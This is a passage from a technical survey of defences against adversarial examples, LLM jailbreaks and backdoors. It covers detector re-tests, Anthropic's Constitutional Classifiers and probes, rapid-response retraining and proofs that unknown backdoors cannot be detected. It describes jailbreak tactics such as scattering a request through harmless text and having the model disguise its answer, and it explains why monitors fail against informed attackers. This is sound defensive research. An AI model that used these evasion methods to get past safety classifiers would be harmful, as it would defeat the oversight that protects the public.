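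Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers should test detectors on more than handwritten digits, use the strongest attacks available and show that an attacker who knows about the detector still fails. They also asked researchers to report both the true and false positive rates, preferably including the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. Accuracy alone is not enough because, on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector with 60% accuracy could catch a fifth of attacks without any false alarms, or catch nearly all of them but also flag most clean images.

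### Thirteen defences in 2020

Researchers took up part of this advice. They tested almost no defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but tested a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner asked that the adaptive attack come last, so that the attacker can attack again if the defender changes the defence.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues asked whether the better testing had produced better defences. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and found attacks that made every one less effective. The table shows the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that six versions of five of these defences handled correctly when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

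| Defence | Original evaluation | After the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that hide the gradient, plus adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% |
| Group of networks with error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Blending the input with other images | About 57% | 44% |
| Removing and reconstructing pixels, plus adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Adversarially trained detectors beside a classifier | 30% | 11% |
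| Adversarially trained detectors acting as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

Adversarial training alone kept accuracy above 40% on the network in the fourth row, so removing and reconstructing pixels had made it less robust. The blending defence added almost nothing to a model that scored 42.5% without it.

Five of the thirteen defences included a detection step. Roth and colleagues assumed that random noise disturbs adversarial examples more than clean images, and reported that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught none in the re-test. Hu and colleagues combined a similar noise test with a count of the steps needed to attack the input again, and flagged inputs that took too many. The attacks in the re-test reduced their classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 without ever triggering the detector. Zhao, Chen and colleagues later flagged inputs that took too few steps.

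The last two rows of the table show the most robust detectors. Yin and colleagues had trained them on adversarial examples and tested them with an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected them to resist attack, and think the remaining 11% and 37% are close to the true figures because the design is simple and longer attacks made little difference. Even so, adversarial training alone achieves more than 37%.

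The thirteen defences are not a random sample, so the study can't show what share of all defences would fail. Its attackers were also unusually skilled. But the developers of twelve of the defences checked the results and agreed with them.

### How to test a defence

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) had already written that other researchers quickly show that most proposed defences are incorrect. They blamed this largely on the difficulty of security evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defences with well-known tools, and similarly concluded that the developers had lacked a good method rather than the technical means.

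A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had worked on another defence. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build an insecure defence that stops it. They want each evaluation to focus on attacks designed by hand for that defence and kept as simple as possible, and to move results against uninformed attackers to an appendix. Automated attacks are no substitute for hand-designed ones. AutoAttack, the best automated attack available at the time, was tested on four of the defences they studied and only partly succeeded against two that their hand-designed attacks broke completely.

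They also describe signs that an evaluation has gone wrong, which a reader can check without running anything:

- The informed attack does no better than the uninformed one. Knowing the defence should help, so the attack probably makes poor use of what it knows.
- The defence still works when the permitted change is enormous. The error-correcting defence kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could move each pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn every image into the same flat grey.
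- The defence outperforms people. One defence for digits claimed over 75% accuracy after an attacker had altered 55 pixels, although 25 are enough to change what a person reads.

When researchers test a classifier with several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the other 50. Averaging the two results suggests an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker can try both attacks on each image and succeed every time.

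### What a strong detector would imply

All of this evidence comes from breaking individual defences, so it doesn't rule out that a new detector could be robust. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector can be converted into a robust classifier. Researchers know fairly well how robust classifiers can currently be made, so if a detector's claimed robustness implies a far better classifier, they have reason to doubt the claim even before anyone attacks the detector.

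In his definition, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image $x$ with label $y$, up to a distance $\epsilon$, if it labels $x$ itself correctly and

$$f(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \text{reject}\} \quad \text{for every } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x, \hat{x}) \le \epsilon$$

A classifier can use the detector to label a possibly attacked input $\hat{x}$ without ever rejecting it. If the detector gives $\hat{x}$ a label, the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label.

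This works for any attack of size up to $\epsilon/2$. The original image $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it, so there is at least one accepted image for the search to find. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. A detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ on 90% of images therefore yields a classifier robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ on at least 90%.

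In an invented example, each input is a single number, with a genuine image of the digit 7 at 0 and a genuine 3 at 10. The detector labels inputs below 2 as "7" and inputs above 8 as "3", and rejects everything in between, so it is robust up to a distance of 7. If an attacker moves the 7 to 3.5, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches from 0 to 7. Every accepted input in that range has the label "7". If the attacker had moved the 7 to 5, the search would have run from 1.5 to 8.5 and found both labels, which is why the guarantee only covers half the distance.

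The search is too slow for the classifier to be usable. For a CIFAR-10 image and a detector robust to changes of 8/255, it covers changes of up to 4/255, which allows nine values for each of the image's 3,072 numbers, or more than $10^{2900}$ images. Tramèr argues that the conversion still matters because it needs no extra training data, and the evidence so far suggests that a shortage of data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images and falls short only on new images. If extra computation when classifying an image does not normally improve robustness, a slow classifier far more robust than the state of the art would be almost as surprising as a fast one.

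Conversely, a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$, though with lower accuracy on clean images. Being able to reject inputs therefore helps, but in principle it only doubles the size of the attack that a defence can handle.

### Fourteen claims

Tramèr applied this to fourteen published detectors. Few had reported robust accuracy in his sense, so for many he estimated it from their error rates:

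$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR} - \text{ordinary error}$$

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks that a detector misses. One CIFAR-10 detector had a false positive rate of 20%, an FNR of 19% and an ordinary error rate of 5%. Subtracting these from 100% gives a score of at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of scored 10% at half the distance.

Twelve of the fourteen claims implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The table lists several, including some about detectors described in earlier sections. "Length" is the Euclidean length of the change, and the other limits apply to each pixel value.

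| Detector | Images and attack limit | Robust accuracy implied at half the limit | Best known classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Digits, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Invariant checking | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Invariant checking | ImageNet, 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, length 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, length 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
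| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Tramèr notes that this doesn't prove any claim false, since a developer might have made a breakthrough without noticing. He also assumed that developers' results held for every possible attack, although most had tested only a fixed set. Some developers could reject that assumption. A developer who claims only to catch the tested attacks has implied nothing about robust classifiers, but has also promised much less security.

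A detector can also pass the check and still fail. The claim by Roth and colleagues implied nothing remarkable, but their detector caught no attacks in the 2020 re-test.

The theory fits the results well for defences whose robustness is proved mathematically rather than estimated by experiment. The best certified classifier that Tramèr cites was provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images under changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector achieved 37% under changes of up to 8/255. With these limits doubled to 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%.

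The proof applies only to detectors that judge each input alone, so it does not cover Blacklight, which compares queries with one another. It also requires a proper measure of distance, which the usual way of measuring the size of adversarial patches does not provide.

### Prior Networks and RAID

Some researchers thought informed attackers could still be stopped. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, built on the finding that dropout was the hardest detector to evade. Dropout measures a model's uncertainty indirectly, by running the model many times, whereas a Prior Network estimates it directly. The network outputs a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities rather than a single set, and it learns to be confident on familiar images and uncertain on others. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100,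 which has different classes. Malinin and Gales trained a second version on adversarial examples too.

They also proposed a sensible measure, the joint success rate, which counts an attack only if it both changes the label and escapes detection. Uninformed iterative attacks had joint success rates above 90% against an ordinary network and against dropout, but at most 15% against the adversarially trained Prior Network.

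Informed attackers got the label they wanted almost 100% of the time on the ordinary network, but 45% and 40% of the time on the two Prior Networks, after many more steps. These percentages count successful attacks whether or not they were detected, so the share that also went undetected may have been lower.

This result is better than those of most detectors in the 2017 study, but the test was probably too easy. The attacks ran for at most 100 steps with a perturbation limit of 40, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255. Tramèr and colleagues regard failure to fully defeat a CIFAR-10 model at 25/255 as evidence that an attack is weak. Malinin and Gales themselves call for tests with stronger attacks, yet conclude that, given appropriate measures of uncertainty, adversarial attacks are "not a great security concern".

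Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020), in *RAID*, used randomness instead. Their detector is a simple classifier, trained on clean and adversarial inputs, that monitors 64 randomly chosen neurons. In an extended version, the defender trains a pool of these classifiers, each on different neurons, and picks one at random for every input. A pool of 32 was as good as a single classifier at detecting ordinary attacks. Eniser and colleagues argue that an informed attacker would have to fool the whole pool at once. They consider this infeasible because the pool can be as large as the defender likes and can mix different kinds of classifier.

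They present this as a "theoretical benefit" and support it with reasoning rather than a test attack. There are reasons to doubt it. Roth and colleagues' detector also used random noise, and an attack designed to work on average over the noise got past it every time. If an attacker can make all the activations resemble those of a genuine image, the defender's choice of neurons no longer matters. Random choice also gives an attacker a new chance with each attempt. An adversarial example that fools only a quarter of the pool has a 94% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts, unless the defender reacts to the alarms set off by the failed ones.

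The detector's performance also depends on which attacks it is trained on. When Eniser and colleagues trained it on attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel and tested it on attacks that limit the total change, its ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing. When they swapped the training and test attacks, it was 0.95.

### Is perfect knowledge too severe a test?

Another response is to accept that well-informed attackers win but question whether real attackers know so much. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether defences that fail against an attacker with full access to the model might still work against a weaker one. It studies how well nine defences perform as an adaptive attacker without that access grows stronger.

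Evidence is mixed on whether keeping a detector secret helps. In the limited-knowledge tests of 2017, hiding the detector's parameters achieved little, though Grosse and colleagues found on their malware data that hiding its existence can achieve more. Malinin and Gales found that informed attacks prepared on one network failed altogether on another, but the same was true of the undefended network, so the failure can't be attributed to the Prior Network. Tramèr and colleagues warn that such transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time even at their best, and that their failure is weak evidence of security.

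As with query monitoring, much depends on whether an attacker can obtain the system and practise in private. If the detector runs only on a company's server and is likely to stay secret, the defender can reasonably give some weight to tests with weaker attackers.

### Newer detectors

The two re-tests and Tramèr's proof date from 2017 to 2021 and deal mostly with small images, so they can't show how the detectors of 2025 and 2026 would fare. Of the 2026 detectors described earlier, GraphRectify has been tested against attackers who knew about it, but the developers of Microsoft's scanner and of NeuroTrace did not run such a test. Until someone does, NeuroTrace's high accuracy on unfamiliar attacks should be treated with the same caution as the 2017 result in which the extra class caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker didn't know it was there.

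## Constitutional Classifiers: inspecting a language model's inputs, activations and outputs

Most of the detectors in those re-tests guarded small image classifiers. Some companies now run detectors around the language models they sell. A common attack on these models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse, such as one for help with making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an evasion attack, but the attacker can write any text, so the defender cannot rely on finding a small perturbation.

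In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on the great majority of questions in a field. Someone without training who wants to carry out a long technical process needs detailed and correct answers at nearly every step, and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be of little use to them.

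### Written rules and generated examples

The defender starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the model may and may not produce. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Listing what is permitted helps keep the classifiers from blocking harmless questions about chemistry.

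A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes questions and answers in every category, so the defender has labelled examples before anyone has attacked. The team varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it produce new attacks. Known attacks therefore shape the training data, as they did for the detectors of 2017, but each example's label depends on its subject, however it is disguised.

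Anthropic trained two language models on this data. The input classifier judges the user's prompt, and the output classifier judges the answer.

### Stopping an answer halfway

Chat services display an answer token by token while the model is still producing it, so the output classifier has to decide before it has the whole text. After each token $t$ it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer there. The training loss for an answer of $T$ tokens is

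$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(y, p_t)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy penalty that TrojAI used to score detectors. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which the team kept, with weight $\lambda$, to regularise training.

Training gradually replaces $p_t$ with the highest estimate so far. Suppose the estimates after three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. In use, the system would stop at the second token, so the lower third estimate would not matter. The running maximum (0.1, 0.7, 0.7) reflects this. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then contributes to learning.

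### The bounty programme and the public demonstration

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it gave at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants had limited knowledge of the system. They knew its architecture and got some feedback on their submissions, but they did not have the classifiers' parameters.

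Over an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, no participant got answers to all ten questions. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained more than five answers, and the most successful participant got six across all their reports.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it turned out that the surrounding software could pass on up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the deployment, not the classifier. That is fair if the aim is to judge the classifier, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

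To relate these results to actual harm, they model an attacker who needs detailed answers for every step of a long process and gets each one with probability 0.6, the rate of their best participant. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative. The steps of a real process are unlikely to be independent, and an attacker can retry the ones that failed.

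The bigger problem with the bounty result is that the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate hardly any customer would accept.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

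Two features of the demonstration favoured the attackers. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and retrained them. The Blacklight team made a similar argument, that a defender who watches the queries can do more than a fixed model.

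### Automated tests

For the automated tests, Sharma and colleagues built smaller classifiers and gave them a longer list of permitted content. They generated jailbreak attempts by combining many techniques, and kept only those that worked on a model without safeguards. The held-out set had 5,681 attempts, made with techniques that the team had not used when varying the training data. Claude's own training blocked 14% of these, and adding the classifiers raised the share blocked to over 95%.

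The classifiers transferred to unfamiliar attacks much better than most of the image detectors of 2017 did. The results may overstate this, though, because the team chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of their own jailbreak attempts as possible, within limits on false alarms. The attempts were also a fixed set, so nobody revised the ones that failed.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

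A comparison on prompts from the bounty programme shows how much each layer contributed. About 16% of the sampled prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. (The first figure is low probably because many participants had altered the meaning of the question to get past the classifiers, so that even a willing model gave nothing harmful.)

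### Judging the whole exchange

In January 2026 Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reported that attackers could exploit the use of separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Some scattered a request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to an output classifier that had not seen the question.

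These disguises made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without them, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. An attacker would therefore have got worse advice, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer so far together with the prompt that led to it. It made attacks harder but increased the computation needed for the safeguards by half. To reduce this, a smaller classifier first screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the larger classifier, which makes the final decision. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the answer, so the defender can set that stage's threshold low.

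### A probe as the first stage

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the guarded model's own activations. TrojAI's probes needed a known trigger to produce their training labels. Here the labels come from a classifier trained with the constitution. For each token, the probe computes

$$z_t = W \cdot \psi_t + b$$

where $\psi_t$ lists the activations from all layers at that token, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. A positive $z_t$ suggests harmful content. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, it would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion.

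During training, the team averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not condemn an exchange. They also had to deal with the fact that each label applies to a whole exchange, although a harmful one may begin with an innocent paragraph. Penalising the probe equally at every token would push it to call that paragraph harmful. They therefore weighted the penalty at each token by

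$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar{z}_s/\tau}}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

In a harmful exchange, the averaged score might be −4 at an early, innocent point and 2 at a later, harmful one. The cross-entropy penalties are then about 4.02 and 0.13. With equal weights, the loss would be 2.07, nearly all of it from correctly judging the early point innocent. The formula gives that point a weight of 0.25%, which reduces the loss to 0.14. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm, which suits a system that cuts off an answer at the first alarm.

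On about 7,000 exchanges recorded from earlier red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system in order to test it), the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. That was nearly as good as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines them for any exchange that the probe escalates:

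$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, and the classifier has narrowly outweighed the probe.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, says that internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than outputs. Work on images gives some reason to doubt this, because attackers who had the parameters found inputs whose activations several detectors classified as normal. Claude's users don't have its parameters, so the claim may hold for them, but it depends on the parameters staying secret.

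### Costs, refusals and successful attacks

Cunningham and colleagues had paid red-teamers try to get four systems to answer eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table gives the computation each system uses relative to the separate input and output classifiers.

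| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

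The clearest gain is lower compute use. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier, which never ran on the rest.

The small counts make the evidence for greater robustness weaker than the rates suggest. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find, and none of their attacks drew out answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's.

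The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, in a shadow deployment, where a system judges real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic's summary calls this an 87% drop, but that compares it with the 0.38-point increase from 2025, which the company measured on a different system with a much smaller sample. The rate is about a third lower than the one in the first row of the table, and slightly higher than those of the two systems before it. Even at 0.05%, most refusals will be mistakes if genuine attempts to get weapons advice are much rarer than that.

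In 2025 and 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and other expert testers, who were better informed, did find universal jailbreaks against some of the best-defended systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that these systems included versions of Anthropic's own.

UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time the British institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a factor of 40. In May 2026 the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

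However, hours of human testing may soon be a poor measure of security. In November 2026 Anthropic announced an automated tester called Anvil. According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), Anvil found a more serious biological-safety jailbreak than human testers had in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. A system that withstands 1,700 hours of human effort might not withstand a day of automated effort, and attackers could build similar tools.

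### A known subject and an unknown wording

Unlike most earlier detectors, Anthropic's defence relies on the defender knowing what the attacker wants, though not how the next attack will be worded. Assuming that the defender knows the attacker's goal is reasonable for weapons, because experts can list the dangerous steps in advance. Microsoft's backdoor scanner had a harder problem at its final stage, because a backdoor's author can choose any behaviour.

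The classifiers give no protection against requests on a subject that the constitution does not cover, however crudely the attacker words them. The British institute's red-team leader reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours and those for other harmful content about 10 minutes, which fits this pattern. Adding a subject means writing new rules, generating new data and training again. This is much easier than collecting real attacks, but somebody still has to think of the subject first.

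A classifier can also miss a subject it was trained to recognise if an attacker disguises it. The first system failed on disguised answers even though its constitution covered their content. The exchange classifier reduces this problem, but it can work only if the exchange as a whole still reveals what the answer is about.

### Rapid response

A defender can also wait for a new jailbreak and learn from it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six known jailbreak strategies and three language models. The defender sees one successful example of each strategy, and a language model writes up to 1,000 imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests. The defender then retrains an input classifier on the imitations and harmless prompts.

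After training on one example of each attack strategy, the retrained classifier reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions it had not been trained on, the reduction was by a factor of more than 15. It refused hardly any more harmless prompts than before.

With all the imitations, 1.3% of attacks succeeded on average across both tests, compared with 12% when the team repeated the single example instead. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules. These worked well on further attacks of the same kind but lost much more of their effectiveness on the altered versions, which is the usual weakness of signatures.

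Rapid response doesn't require the defender to know about an attack in advance, but the defender learns of it only after it has worked at least once. The defender must also notice that it worked, and Peng and colleagues assume that a later review can recognise harmful answers. They accept that the approach is inadequate if one answer can do serious harm. It is better suited to long processes, where an attacker has to keep the jailbreak working through many exchanges and the defender may respond in time.

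Peng and colleagues also fixed their altered attacks in advance. An attacker who knew the defender was retraining could choose a next variation that the imitations were unlikely to cover. The researchers mention this danger but leave it for further research.

### Newer safeguards

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026 and that could help detect misuse. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

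On Claude Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer might also affect its assessment of the conversation. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for a system that blocks answers, though it may be acceptable for one that selects conversations for review.

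Google DeepMind has put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and, like Anthropic, got the best accuracy for the money by combining them with a language-model classifier. They also found that existing probe designs performed badly when inputs went from short to long, so they had to develop new ones. Anthropic cut every exchange to 20,000 tokens when it compared its probe with separate classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how well the probe works on much longer conversations.

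## Proofs about detecting unknown backdoors

Someone who downloads a model and fears a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor what it would make the model do. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that a detector that has to cope with every possible backdoor can't guarantee better results than guessing, unless the data are extremely simple. Cryptographers had already constructed particular backdoors that no efficient detector can find.

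### Detection as a hypothesis test

Suppose someone collects $N$ training samples, each an input with its label. Clean samples follow a probability distribution $P_0$. An attacker replaces a fraction $\gamma$ of them with samples from another distribution $P_b$, such as pictures of stop signs with stickers, labelled "speed limit". A standard algorithm then trains a model on the mixture, and the detector has to decide whether an attack took place.

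Pichler and colleagues use a fair coin flip to decide whether the detector gets a clean case or a poisoned one. The detector's error is the probability that its answer is wrong, which is the average of its false positive rate and the share of attacks it misses. Guessing gives an error of 0.5, and so does answering "clean" every time.

They measure how much the two distributions differ by the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the distributions give to any event $A$:

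$$\text{TV}(P_0, P_b) = \max_A \left| P_0(A) - P_b(A) \right|$$

If clean data contain four images equally often and poisoned data contain only two of the four, the probability of drawing one of those two is 0.5 in clean data and 1 in poisoned data, so the distance is 0.5. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no samples in common.

Pichler and colleagues compare four types of detector:

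| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some clean samples |
| 1 | The training data and some clean samples |
| 2 | The training data and the exact clean distribution |
| 3 | The training data, the clean distribution and the backdoor distribution |

A buyer who inspects a finished model is in the position of a Type 0 detector. Each later type can reproduce whatever the previous one had. A detector with the training data can train the model itself, and one with the exact clean distribution can draw its own clean samples. So if a detector with both the training data and the exact clean distribution cannot succeed, neither can the buyer.

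### When poisoned data look almost clean

Even a detector that knows both distributions fails if they are too similar. For this best-informed detector, Pichler and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that

$$\text{error} \ge \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\text{TV}(P_0, P_b)$$

With 1,000 training samples, 1% of them poisoned, and a distance of 0.01, the error is at least 0.5 − (10/2) × 0.01 = 0.45. A distance of 0.01 means that each poisoned sample can be paired with a clean one so that the two are identical 99% of the time. About ten samples are poisoned, so on average only 0.1 of them differ from their clean counterparts. The poisoned training set is therefore identical to a clean one in at least 90% of cases, and in those cases the detector can do no better than chance.

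This limit isn't very worrying in itself, because such slight poisoning might not teach the model anything. Pichler and colleagues therefore consider only attacks whose distance from the clean data is at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is small. A detector that knows both distributions can catch these easily. If $\beta$ is 0.001 and the attacker has replaced all the data, a single sample brings the error down to 0.0005.

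### The impossibility theorem

Take away the backdoor distribution, and the detector needs an enormous amount of data. Let $|\mathcal{X}|$ be the number of different samples that could exist. By Theorem 1, a detector that knows the clean distribution can keep its error at or below $\alpha$ for every allowed pair of distributions only if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal{X}| - 1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

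If the number of possible samples is infinite, no finite training set is large enough for a detector to guarantee an error below 0.5.

In the proof, clean samples are drawn uniformly from $|\mathcal{X}|$ possibilities. The attacker secretly picks $M$ of these at random, where $M$ is at most $\beta|\mathcal{X}|$, and draws every poisoned sample from this list. The two distributions are far apart because poisoned samples are always on the list and clean ones rarely are. But the detector doesn't know the list, so each poisoned sample on its own looks like a clean one. The only clue is that samples drawn from a short list repeat more often. If no sample repeats, the poisoned training set has exactly the same distribution as a clean one.

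The probability that no item repeats is at least $e^{-N^2/(M-N)}$, so the detector's error is at least half of that. In a hypothetical example with 10 million possible samples and $\beta = 0.1$, the list can hold a million items. With 100 training samples, the error is at least 0.495. With 1,000, repeats are more likely and the lower bound falls to 0.18. More training data helps the defender here because repeated items can reveal the list.

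Real data leave no such hope. There are $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. For an error of at most 0.1 with $\beta = 0.001$, the small terms in the bound hardly matter, and

$$N \ge \sqrt{0.001 \times 10^{236} \times \ln 5} \approx 4 \times 10^{116}$$

Pichler and colleagues calculate that the defender would need at least $10^{3697}$ images for CIFAR-10. By comparison, the standard training set of handwritten digits has 60,000. Tables with a few columns require fewer examples, but a well-known set of census records would still require over a billion rows. Among their examples, only Iris, a table of flower measurements, has a bound as low as a few dozen.

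The bound does not depend on the poisoned fraction or the number of clean samples. Collecting more clean data does not help the defender, since the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of what clean data look like. The same argument applies to a detector that checks single inputs while the model runs. If clean and triggered inputs are equally common and the number of possible samples is infinite, that detector cannot guarantee better results than guessing either.

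Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when there are very few possible samples. The detector counts how often each sample occurs and raises an alarm if the frequencies are too far from the clean distribution. With ten possible samples, a tenth of the data poisoned and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before, their formula guarantees success with about 26,500 training samples. Neither result covers the many problems between these tiny ones and those for which Theorem 1 rules out detection.

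### An attack on one statistical test

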